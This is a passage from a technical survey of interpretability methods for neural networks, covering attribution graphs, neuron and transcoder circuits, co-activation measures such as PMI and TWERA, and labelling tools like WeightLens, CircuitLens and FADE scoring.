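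The team compared RelP with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in the output. The task was to name the recipient in sentences where one person gives an object to another. The team used 100 pairs of prompts, with the two people's names swapped in the second prompt of each pair. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the measured effects had a correlation of 0.006 with estimates from ordinary gradients and 0.956 with estimates from RelP. RelP also did better across the other seven models, particularly on MLP outputs and the residual stream. The researchers summed the estimates over all the entries in each vector, so these scores are for whole outputs and don't show that RelP is equally accurate for single neurons.

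### Neuron circuits and feature circuits

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied RelP to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by attribution, kept the top ones, set all the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also ran the reverse test, removing the chosen neurons to check that the preference disappeared.

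About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, which made the neuron circuits about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured features partly because their neuron baseline was the MLP's output vector, in which the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Using the activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP closed most of the remaining gap and needed only one backward pass, while the previous attribution method, integrated gradients, used ten.

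The result covers four sentence templates for one grammatical task, and the comparison was with sparse autoencoders, not the transcoders used in most attribution graphs. But Arora and colleagues also traced the question about Dallas in the chat version of the model. They found 257 neurons with high attributions and picked out 23 with meaningful labels, which they sorted into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude, but this is less surprising because Arora and colleagues chose the neurons partly by their labels.

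One neuron in the "say a capital" group had the automatic label "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". On most of the 50 similar questions in the dataset, steering this neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

### Which unit to label

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. The study examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and counted a feature as a match if its encoder and decoder vectors both pointed in nearly the same direction as one neuron's weights. In the late layers of the Gemma models, matched features made up 5.9% to 37.1% of all features, depending on the model's size, but 57.9% to 82.8% of feature activations, because they fire more often than other features. In the last third of layers, they made up at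 least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder but one. Matched features were less common in early layers.

The features that matched neurons were also more reproducible. Two transcoders of 32,000 features, trained on the same layer from different random starting points, had 9,800 features in common, and 7,600 of these also matched a neuron. With a million features, the number in common rose only to 22,000.

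Attributions depend on derivatives, and the Jacobian of a transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B had a similarity of about 0.3 to that of the real MLP. The matched features alone scored about the same, and the rest scored about 0.05. An edge through an unmatched feature may therefore carry little information about how the original layer responds to small changes in its input.

This is a good reason to consider labelling neurons directly in late layers. A neuron is part of the model, so its label doesn't depend on which transcoder someone trained. But a neuron in a gated MLP needs two labels, because its positive and negative activations occur on different inputs and push the output in opposite directions. The labels are also most reliable for strong activations. In an automatic test, the top activations of neurons were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but neurons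 did worse when the test included weaker activations. Features matched to neurons fire only about a third as often as those neurons, so a feature's label may be too narrow for the neuron it resembles.

Features still have advantages in early layers and for specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked the text that activated each one most strongly. The feature fired on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, but the neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to red.

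Results are mixed on whether neurons or transcoders make the better replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues set all neuron activations below a threshold to zero and found that transcoders beat neurons on every measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski also got poor results from a small set of active neurons, until they trained one linear correction to the output. The neurons then reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but were still worse at reproducing the MLP outputs. Most of this work used transcoders that write to a single layer, so the results may not carry over to the cross-layer transcoders in the Dallas study.

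### Pruning the graph

Whichever unit researchers choose, they have to prune the graph, and direct edges to the output are a poor guide to what to keep because they miss indirect effects. For example, the "Texas" features matter partly because they activate "say Austin" features, which then raise the logit. Dunefsky and colleagues trace such paths backwards from a target. They keep the sources with the highest attributions, find the most important sources of those, and repeat. This method may drop a path early because its last step is weak, even if the path would have turned out to be important.

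Ameisen and colleagues instead score every node by its influence along all paths. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for the target's incoming edges. In the example above, A has 0.75 of the influence on the target and B has 0.25. If the target in turn has 0.4 of the influence on a logit, A's influence on the logit through this path is $0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.3$. If $N$ is the matrix of these fractions, the total over paths of every length is

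$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. If there are several candidate output tokens, the researchers weight each one by its probability. They keep the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes all but one in 500 edges.

These thresholds were chosen by hand, and they greatly affect what a reader sees. For one acronym prompt, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. A measure of how fully the graph accounts for the inputs to its important nodes fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then 0.58. A component missing from a pruned graph may still have had some effect. Because the scores use absolute values, a component can also score highly by suppressing the answer, so anyone writing a label has to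 check the signs of the edges.

### Edges and interventions

An edge in an attribution graph estimates how much one component contributes to another on a single prompt, and measuring the actual effect requires an intervention. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making these graphs, has separate functions for computing the edges and running interventions.

The two can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose the target in the example has no other inputs, so its preactivation is $3 + 1 = 4$, and its threshold is 2.5. Removing A lowers the preactivation to 1, which is below the threshold, so the target switches off. Its activation falls by 4, although A's edge was only 3. In a real model, removing A might also activate another component that partly compensates for the loss. The graph normally leaves that component out because it was inactive on the original run.

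Treating attention patterns as fixed is a more serious limitation, because the graph then leaves out why the model attends to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this back to the earlier "Sally". But the model attends to that word because "Aunt" came before it, and no edge in the graph represents this.

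Edges are still useful predictions. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn in the original model and measured the change in later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence estimated from the graph. They held attention patterns fixed in these experiments too, so they did not test effects that work by changing attention. The correlation is also partly built in. With attention fixed, a direct edge between two features is almost certain to pass such a test, because the intervention adds or removes the same vector that the edge formula uses. It is more informative to check whether changing one feature alters components several steps later, as the graph predicts. The replacement model is less reliable for these longer effects. One layer after an intervention, its response had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the original model's,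 and the match got worse with each further layer.

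## Activation correlation and how it is combined with attribution

Data on which components are active together (co-activation) can help separate real connections from interference. One pass over a dataset provides this data for any pair of components and takes far less compute than intervening on each component in turn. But co-activation alone is a poor guide to influence, so several methods combine it with weights or attributions.

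### Three measures

Pearson correlation compares the activations of a source $s$ and a target $t$ across all the tokens in a dataset:

$$r_{st} = \frac{\text{cov}(a_s, a_t)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_t}$$

This is the formula for the simulation score, with a second component's activations in place of the simulator's predictions.

The other two measures ignore the strength of activations and only count tokens. Let $P(t)$ be the fraction of tokens on which the target is active, and $P(s,t)$ the fraction on which both components are. The conditional co-activation rate is the share of the target's active tokens on which the source is active too:

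$$P(s \mid t) = \frac{P(s,t)}{P(t)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often the two are active together with how often this would happen if they were independent:

$$\text{PMI}(s,t) = \log_2 \frac{P(s,t)}{P(s)\,P(t)}$$

A PMI of 0 means that they coincide exactly as often as chance predicts, and a PMI of 3 means eight times as often.

Suppose a target is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, and every activation is either 0 or 1. Four possible sources would have these values:

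| Source | Active tokens | Shared with the target | Conditional rate | PMI | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 0.89 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 1.00 |
| D | 900 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

D has a high conditional rate only because it is active almost everywhere. PMI and correlation correct for this, but PMI exaggerates coincidences between rare components. For example, B has a PMI of 3.6 because of a single shared token.

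For sparse features, "active" simply means above zero, but for neurons the counts depend on where the researcher sets the threshold.

### Direction, shared causes and sign

Correlation and PMI are symmetric between source and target, so they can't show which one affects the other. The conditional rate is asymmetric (A is active on 80% of the target's tokens, while the target is active on all of A's), but the difference only reflects how common each component is. Layer order rules out one direction, since a feature in layer 10 can't affect one in layer 3 within a single forward pass, but it doesn't show that the layer 3 feature has any effect on the layer 10 feature.

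Two components may also be active together because they share a cause. Across many prompts like the one about Dallas, features for "Texas" and "say a capital" would probably be correlated, since the prompts mention both a place in Texas and the word "capital". But when Lindsey and colleagues weakened the "Texas" features in steering experiments, the "say a capital" features barely changed, so "Texas" doesn't seem to be an important cause of "say a capital".

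The sign of an influence is just as hard to infer from co-activation. Suppose two features both respond to the word "capital", and the earlier one reduces the later one's activation from 5 to 3. Their co-activation is high, but the influence is negative. If the earlier feature instead switched the later one off, the two would never be active together, which for sparse features looks much like having no connection. Two independent features that are each active on one token in 1,000 should coincide on only one token in a million. If two features this sparse never coincide, their correlation is about −0.001, compared with 0 for independent features.

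Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku where features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. A filter that keeps only co-active pairs would discard this connection, even though it helps explain why the model sometimes makes up an answer. The researchers found it by comparing prompts about a known name, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an unknown one, such as "Michael Batkin", and looking at the features active on at least one prompt in each pair.

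### Target-weighted expected residual attribution

On a single token, a source contributes $a_s V_{st}$ to the target through the residual stream, where $V_{st}$ is the virtual weight. To get one number for a whole dataset, Ameisen and colleagues average this contribution over tokens. Their simpler version, expected residual attribution (ERA), includes only the tokens on which the target is active:

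$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise, so a weak activation of the target counts as much as a strong one. Weak activations are often polysemantic, so the researchers prefer a version that weights each token by the target's activation. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

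$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active. When all activations are 0 or 1, it equals the conditional co-activation rate. If sources A and B in the example both have a virtual weight of 1, their TWERA values are 0.8 and 0.1. C is always active with the target, but if its virtual weight is 0, its TWERA is also 0. The method thus suppresses two kinds of misleading connection: large weights between features that rarely activate together, and frequent co-activation between features with no direct connection.

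Weighting by the target matters when the target's activation varies. Suppose a target has an activation of 10 on one token and 1 on ten others. Source X is active only on the first token, and source Y only on the other ten. Both have an activation of 2 when active and a virtual weight of 1. ERA gives Y ten times the value of X because Y is active with the target on ten times as many tokens. TWERA gives them both a value of 1.

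A source can have a high TWERA without explaining when the target fires. If D also has a virtual weight of 1, its TWERA is 0.9, the highest of the four. This is its correct average contribution, since D adds 1 to the target's preactivation on nine of the ten tokens where the target is active. But D adds the same amount on 891 tokens where the target is inactive. A is more useful for a label because it is active only when the target is. It would make sense to check PMI or correlation as well before naming a feature after its top sources.

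#### How much it changes the picture

Ameisen and colleagues tried TWERA on the "say a game name" feature whose largest virtual weights had been hard to interpret. Sorting by TWERA put many more interpretable features at the top of the list. It kept the clearest connections from the original list, including one to an "Ultimate frisbee" feature, and dropped many unrelated ones.

This is encouraging, but part of the improvement would probably occur even if the weights were meaningless. Features active on the same text tend to be about the same subject, so sorting by co-activation alone should also produce a sensible-looking list. A good control would be to shuffle the virtual weights among the sources and see how much less interpretable the list becomes.

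TWERA also does much more than remove interference. Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values. For example, a source with a weight of 0.02 and an average activation of 50 on the target's tokens gets a value of 1, more than A gets with a weight of 1. Such a connection may be real, because a small weight and a large activation can produce a large contribution, but it may also be noise, because co-activation can magnify accidental weights as well as meaningful ones.

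*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) points out that this makes TWERA sensitive to the choice of dataset. If A were active on only two of the target's ten active tokens in another dataset, its TWERA would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, although the model had not changed. A label based on the top sources could change too, much as the top-activating sentences of BERT's neurons changed between datasets.

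A source that matters may also get a low value because TWERA includes only the direct path through the residual stream, which connects features on the same token. A feature that is active on "Dallas" may never be active on the same token as one that promotes "Austin" at the end of the prompt. Their TWERA would then be 0, even if attention carried information from one to the other. Ameisen and colleagues consider computing a separate set of weights for every attention head, but this would require understanding where each head attends and would still miss paths through several heads.

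The other reason is that several narrow features may share one role. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts. Suppose a target always gets its input from one of five such features, each active on two of the target's ten tokens. With virtual weights of 1, each feature would have a TWERA of only 0.2, less than a single source active half the time. One would have to add the values across the group to see how much the target depends on that role.

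Despite these problems, global weights have given some useful results. For example, the inputs to features for "harmful requests" include features for many specific kinds of harm. But Ameisen and colleagues found most such connections hard to understand and relied mainly on graphs of single prompts.

Activations can also be combined with attributions in ways other than averaging. Golimblevskaia and colleagues take the inputs that activate a feature and cluster them by which components contributed. Other methods compare components by their attribution profiles.

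### Whole classes of images

Researchers were combining activations and attributions over large datasets in image models several years before TWERA. In *SUMMIT*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) present a system that shows how an image classifier recognises a whole class, such as a species of fish. They applied it to InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, using a dataset of 1.2 million images. The units in their graphs are channels, which they treat as neurons. Each channel applies one learned filter across the entire image.

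For every image in a class, Summit records the most active channels in each of nine main layers, then counts how many images each channel appears for. It also uses intermediate results from the network's calculation to estimate how much each channel contributes to channels in the next layer, and counts how often each connection is among the most influential. The channel counts give the nodes of a graph, and the connection counts give its edges. Personalized PageRank then selects the most important part of the graph to display. Hohman and colleagues call the result an attribution graph, but it summarises thousands of images rather than a single input.

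To help people interpret a channel, Summit shows example images next to synthetic ones designed to activate the channel as strongly as possible. The graph for the tench, a yellow-brown fish, contains a channel that seems to respond to hands holding a fish. Its inputs include channels for scales, fish and people. These inputs make the label "hands holding fish" easier to believe, because they match its parts. The graph also suggests that the classifier uses people as evidence for a tench, presumably because many of the photographs show someone holding their catch. A list of fish-related channels might not reveal this. To confirm it, one could cover the hands in the photographs and see whether the classifier becomes less confident.

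Counting can summarise a large dataset, but it loses information. A channel that only just makes the list for an image counts as much as one that activates far more strongly. Each channel is also counted separately, so the counts don't measure co-activation. If two channels each appear for half of the tench images, they might appear for the same half or for opposite halves. *NeuroCartography* (2021), a later system for image models, groups neurons by shared concepts and by co-occurrence.

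Summit treats each class separately, which clearly helps labelling because it limits the graph to components that are active on related inputs. The study by Ameisen and colleagues does the same by using only addition prompts. But a label based on the tench graph may describe only what a channel does for tench, and the channel may have a different role in other classes.

### Comparing co-activation with interventions

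If co-activation reliably predicted the effects of interventions, researchers could avoid much computation. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, reports strong agreement between co-activation and intervention effects. The study's main model is Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity data from individual cells. Its tokens are genes, ordered by their activity in the cell.

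Kendiukhov took 120 features from sparse autoencoders trained on Geneformer, set each one to zero in 200 cells, and measured the change in every feature in later layers. A later feature counted as a causal target if the change was reasonably large and had the same direction in more than 70% of cells. This took 7.5 hours of computing, so testing all of the model's roughly 82,500 features at the same rate would take about 5,000 hours.

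An earlier analysis used PMI to find features in different layers that tend to be active together. Kendiukhov found that 91% to 95% of the causal targets were also PMI targets, and concluded that this agreement validates both methods.

However, the PMI analysis had identified nearly every feature as a target, so any set of features would have had a high overlap with it. The number of live features in each layer comes from a companion paper, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026). Dividing the number of PMI targets by the number of live features gives the overlap to expect if the causal targets had been chosen at random:

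| Layers | PMI targets | Live features | Causal targets | Reported overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 4,101 | 4,576 | 1,113 | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 4,369 | 4,598 | 996 | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 11 to 17 | 4,205 | 4,580 | 881 | 91.7% | 91.8% |

The reported overlap is almost exactly what chance would produce. The largest difference, between layers 0 and 5, is about 11 of the 1,113 causal targets, well within random variation. Using all 4,608 features in each layer, including dead ones, barely changes the expected values, which become 89.0%, 94.8% and 91.3%.

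It isn't surprising that PMI produced so many targets. The companion paper counts a feature as active if it is among the 32 most active of the 4,608 features at that position, and treats a PMI above 3 as a strong link. A rare feature that is active at 50 of the 500,000 positions in the analysis should coincide with an average feature about 0.35 times by chance, so three coincidences are enough for a strong link. With thousands of possible partners, most features will have at least one strong link.

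A more basic problem with the comparison is that the two analyses shared no source features, so no connection appeared in both. If zeroing source X changes target T, and T is often active with an unrelated source Y, T would count as a match, even though this doesn't show whether X and T are active together.

A fair test would calculate the PMI between each of the 120 zeroed features and every later feature, then check whether the features with the highest PMI were the ones that changed. It would compare targets that are active about equally often, because common features may be more likely to pass the test for causal effects. The data may already exist, because 97.4% to 99.8% of source features in the companion paper had at least one strong PMI link. Until someone runs such a test, the overlap is not evidence for or against using co-activation to predict the effects of interventions.

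Unlike PMI, the interventions show the sign of each effect. In about 80% of the causal connections, removing the source lowered the target's activation. Kendiukhov calls these connections "inhibitory", which is misleading because the source had been raising the target's activation. In the other 20%, removing the source raised the target's activation, so the source had been suppressing it.

Co-activation is even less reliable for features that have no label yet. The companion paper sorts Geneformer's features into 6 to 12 co-activation groups per layer and finds that 95% to 98.5% of features without a known biological role share a group with features that have one. Sharing a group is weak evidence of sharing a role, because the groups cover at least 96% of all live features, and Kendiukhov warns that with so few groups, sharing one may be almost unavoidable.

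There is some evidence that co-activation can help predict the results of steering. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four language models and measured how consistent each feature's effect on the logits was and how much steering it disturbed other features. A combination of statistics collected beforehand, including co-activation, predicted these results better than a feature's frequency or typical activation did, although the advantage was weaker in Gemma-2-2B. The strongest predictors varied between models, but Duan singles out the geometry of the features' directions and their direct effects on the logits, not co-activation. The predictions covered how cleanly a feature can be steered, but didn't identify which other features would change.

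## Labelling a single component from its weights and connections

TWERA uses co-activation data to filter out misleading virtual weights, so its results change with the dataset. At ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Golimblevskaia and colleagues presented two other ways to turn connections into labels. Both label transcoder features one at a time. WeightLens works from learned weights and needs no dataset. CircuitLens uses a dataset to trace which earlier tokens made a feature fire and what the feature then contributed to the output.

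### WeightLens

Tokens have virtual weights to features too. The weight is the dot product of the token's embedding and the feature's encoder vector, and a feature that responds to one word should have an unusually large weight from that word. (Vocabulary projection uses the decoder vector instead.)

In later layers, a feature may learn about the word from an earlier feature instead. WeightLens therefore starts at layer 0 and works upwards, so that each feature can inherit tokens from the labels of earlier ones. For every feature, it goes through these steps:

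1. Compute the virtual weight from every token in the vocabulary, and keep the outliers as candidates.
2. Compute the virtual weight from every feature in earlier layers, find the outliers, and add the tokens in their labels to the candidates.
3. Run each candidate token through the model on its own, and keep it only if it activates the feature.
4. Merge different forms of the same word, such as "plot" and "plots".

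The remaining tokens are the label, and no explainer is involved. An optional extra step adds the tokens that the feature most strongly promotes.

An outlier is a weight with a high z-score, which is its distance from the average weight, measured in standard deviations. If the weights from one layer average 0 and have a standard deviation of 0.05, a weight of 0.5 has a z-score of 10.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues state two assumptions behind this procedure. The first is that virtual weights indicate a meaningful relationship only if they are much larger than the rest, so the method looks for outliers. The second is that a feature should activate on a token in any context if the weights strongly support that token and it fits the concept the feature represents, so the method tests each candidate alone.

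Size alone is not enough, because even some of the largest virtual weights are probably interference. The labelling therefore has to rely heavily on the test in step 3.

#### A feature for "all"

Feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B (L20F8684) fires on forms of the word "all". But the tokens with the largest direct weights are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are the ends of names (Phnom Penh, Charles de Gaulle, Kaiser Permanente) and have no obvious connection to "all". None of them activates the feature, so WeightLens discards them.

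The relevant tokens come from an earlier feature, L18F8684, whose direct weights do point to "All", "all" and "ALL". L20F8684 can inherit these tokens through its extremely strong connection to L18F8684. Dunefsky and colleagues found that direct projection worked reasonably well in GPT-2, but this example shows that it can fail completely in another model.

An attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all" mostly fits this account. The embedding of "all" contributes 60.67 to L18F8684, and the next largest contribution is 8.39. L20F8684 gets 8.03 from L18F8684, but it gets 8.91 from the embedding of "all". So the word has a direct effect on L20F8684 that direct projection missed. The projection can miss such an effect because it ranks the whole vocabulary, including tokens that are not in the prompt, and leaves out paths through attention.

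The graph also contains two of the strong connections that WeightLens found, which gives some support to the assumption about outliers. But this evidence comes from only one prompt, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the same connections matter wherever "all" appears.

#### What the test removes

L21F199 fires mainly on insects that live on plants, but one of its strongest connections comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. The test removes the tokens inherited from that feature. Without the test, wrong tokens would pass into the labels of later features, and the errors would build up from layer to layer.

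The test can also remove tokens that belong in the label. L3F9607 fires on the word "receptor" and on plotting commands in Python code. A feature for "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to L3F9607, but neither word activates L3F9607 on its own, presumably because it needs the surrounding code. WeightLens keeps only "receptor". Neuronpedia's label, "snippets of python code using matplotlib", covers the code but leaves out "receptor".

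Many features have no token that activates them in isolation, and WeightLens can't label these. It found validated tokens for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share is lowest in the middle layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest the cause may be rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding word order that GPT-2 doesn't use. They did not test this, and the models differ in many other ways.

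In the Dallas prompt, a feature that fires on "is" because of "Dallas" and "capital" would probably have no label. The word "is" alone shouldn't activate it, and it doesn't fire on "Dallas" or "capital".

WeightLens labels also depend on the transcoder. The test runs the real model, so it gives good evidence that a token activates the feature, but it doesn't show that the model uses the connection through which the feature inherited the token. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a possible remedy called Jacobian matching, which penalises a transcoder during training if its derivatives differ from the original layer's. This should push the transcoder to compute its outputs in a similar way to the layer.

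### CircuitLens

CircuitLens is for features that depend on context. It starts by sampling 100 texts from across the feature's whole range of activation. Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, so a uniform random sample would contain almost only weak ones. CircuitLens instead sorts the activations into 20 bins and gives each activation in a bin of $n$ a weight of $1/n^{0.9}$. The first text is then only about twice as likely to come from a bin with 10,000 activations as from a bin with 10.

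For each text, CircuitLens estimates how much each earlier token contributed to the feature's activation through each attention head. It keeps the token on which the feature fired and any tokens with outlying contributions, and replaces everything else with gap marks. The explainer receives only these fragments, so it doesn't have to infer which part of a long passage mattered.

To find the feature's effects, CircuitLens lets the model continue the text for 15 tokens from the point where the feature is most active. It then uses attribution to find which of the new tokens the feature contributed to, and adds them to the fragment. In most layers, a feature mainly influences the first new token, but in late layers its influence can extend over a phrase.

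#### Two examples

L12F619 fires on words that show no general pattern when viewed alone. Once CircuitLens has removed the irrelevant text, the remaining fragments show that the feature responds to references to something already mentioned. Some of these references repeat the earlier word, while others use "the", "this", "former" or "latter". In the made-up sentence "She bought a lamp and a chair, but the latter broke", the fragment might contain just "chair" and "latter".

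This hypothesis is much better than one based only on a list of the active words. One could test it by removing the first mention and checking whether the activation falls. The attributions treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can't show how the model finds the right earlier word, which is arguably the more interesting part of resolving a reference.

A feature's effect on the model's output can reveal a role that its top-activating examples don't. L21F91 fires on "on" and on certain verbs, so a label based on those examples might describe it as a feature for prepositions or scientific prose. Its main effect is to help produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". When one text stops at "shall be conducted on", the model continues with "the basis of the results". When another stops at "is proposed", the model starts a new sentence, "The mechanism is based on the existence of".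 In that second example, the words the feature influenced come several tokens after the one on which it fired, so a list of the tokens immediately after the active one would miss them.

The evidence for this effect is still an attribution, not an intervention.

### Splitting a component with several meanings

If a component has several unrelated meanings, a single label will probably describe only the most common one. One remedy is to use the circuit to sort the examples into groups before labelling them. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) did this in *PURE* with neurons in ResNet image classifiers. They assumed that a neuron with two meanings gets its input from two different sets of earlier neurons.

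For each neuron, the method takes the 100 images that activate it most and uses activation times gradient to calculate how much every neuron in the previous layer contributed. This gives one list of attributions per image. The method then uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the lists into two groups, and treats each group as a separate "virtual neuron". A new image belongs to the virtual neuron whose average list is closest to the image's own list.

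One neuron responded to hairy dogs in some images and mazes in others. Another responded to both lipstick and boars. To test PURE on many neurons, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the relevant part and measured visual similarity with CLIP, a model that places similar images close together. PURE produced tighter and better separated groups than an earlier method that clustered images by the activations in the neuron's own layer.

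The comparison is useful because both methods start from the same images. Activations reflect everything in an image, while attributions reflect only what contributed to one neuron's response. If a neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, an aeroplane or a boat in the image changes the activations but should have little effect on the attributions.

The study has two main limitations. It relied on CLIP instead of human judgments, and k-means always produces the number of groups it is given, so it splits even a neuron with only one meaning.

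#### Clustering by shared contributors

CircuitLens avoids choosing the number of groups in advance. For each text, it lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to the activation. A head counts separately for each distance between the token it read from and the token on which the feature fired. CircuitLens then removes contributors that appear for only a few texts and compares the remaining sets with Jaccard similarity:

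$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two texts have four contributors each and share three of them, there are five different contributors in total and the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. DBSCAN, a clustering method that groups points with enough close neighbours, then forms the clusters and leaves isolated texts as outliers. (The paper's appendix names a variant, HDBSCAN.)

GPT-4o mini labels each cluster in fewer than 20 words. It is instructed to look for repeated words, punctuation and grammatical patterns before considering meanings, and to answer "No concept found" if nothing recurs. It then merges the cluster labels into one sentence of fewer than 30 words.

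Feature L21F612 shows how this can help. In one cluster, it fires on common words such as "and", "our" and "in", and helps the model predict the names of body parts, such as "knee" after "flexion in". Its inputs in this cluster include earlier features for anatomy and joint diseases. A second cluster gets input from features for dashes, and a third from medical and abbreviation features. An explainer given only the top examples could easily miss the smaller clusters.

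The number of clusters isn't a reliable count of a feature's meanings. Features in layer 7 of Gemma have 4.5 clusters on average, compared with 1.05 in layer 0 and 2.95 in layer 21, but some clusters subdivide a single concept. The method split the texts for a colour feature into white clothes and green or black containers, and left a grey mouse and a blue frock as outliers. A looser setting put all of these texts in one cluster. The feature's final label was about colours, clothing and materials, much like the labels from simpler methods.

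CircuitLens also takes far more compute than WeightLens. On one Nvidia A100 GPU, recording the activations takes about 5 hours for the whole model. For every 1,000 features, analysing the inputs takes another 8 hours and examining 15 output tokens takes 12. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, each with a transcoder of about 16,000 features, so running both analyses on every feature would take roughly 8,500 GPU-hours.

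### The four FADE scores

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared their labels with others using four scores from *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a paper from their own research group. Each score lies between 0 and 1. Three measure how well a label describes what activates a component, and the fourth measures how well it describes the component's effect on the output. Boggust and colleagues used the same scores to evaluate their structured labels.

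**Clarity** measures whether someone could use the label to write text that activates the component. A language model writes passages from the label, and the researchers compare the activations on these with activations on random passages from a dataset. If $p$ is the proportion of pairs in which the written passage activates the component more, the score is

$$|2p - 1|$$

A label that wins 90% of the pairs scores 0.8, and one that wins half scores 0. The absolute value allows for neurons that represent a concept with negative activations.

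**Responsiveness** uses the same formula, but on real text. The researchers select passages with high and low activations, and a language model rates each as a clear match for the label, a partial match or no match. They discard the partial matches and check whether the clear matches activate the component more than the non-matches do.

**Purity** measures whether other kinds of text also activate the component, using the same ratings. The researchers rank the passages by activation and calculate the average precision. At each matching passage, they note what proportion of the passages so far are matches, and they average these proportions. If the only matches are in first and third place, the score is the average of 1 and 2/3, or about 0.83.

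**Faithfulness** measures whether steering the component makes the model write about the concept in the label. The researchers multiply the activation by several factors, let the model continue random passages, and have a language model judge the results. If $R_0$ is the proportion of continuations that match the label when the component is switched off, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest proportion for any factor, then

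$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If 10% of continuations match with the component off and 28% match at the best setting, the score is 0.2.

The first three scores can differ a lot for the same label. One feature responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". A language model given this label will probably write about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high because the passages that activate the feature contain the word "belt".

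Using several scores also exposes problems that a single score would miss. Puri and colleagues selected the 10% of Transluce's labels for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons that had the best simulation scores. These labels were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity.

Faithfulness doesn't measure whether the steered text makes sense, and it can't detect a component that works by suppressing a concept. It also takes the best result from several factors, so random variation can produce a score slightly above zero even if steering has no effect.

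### WeightLens against labels from top examples

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared their methods with two sets of labels from top-activating examples. One set came from Neuronpedia and the other from MaxAct*, a method by Puri and colleagues that gives the explainer 15 texts drawn at random from a feature's 1,000 strongest activations. They had refined its prompts using FADE, so it is a fairly demanding baseline.

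The tests covered about 250 features in each of ten layers of Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the average of the ten published layer scores.

| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens + promoted tokens | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens + promoted tokens, rewritten by an explainer | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
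| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

WeightLens had higher clarity but lower purity than both baselines in all ten layers. In layer 21, for example, it scored 0.71 for clarity and 0.65 for purity, compared with 0.53 and 0.74 for MaxAct*. Its small average lead in responsiveness comes from layer 12 onwards, where it did better than MaxAct* after trailing it in layers 0, 4, 7 and 10.

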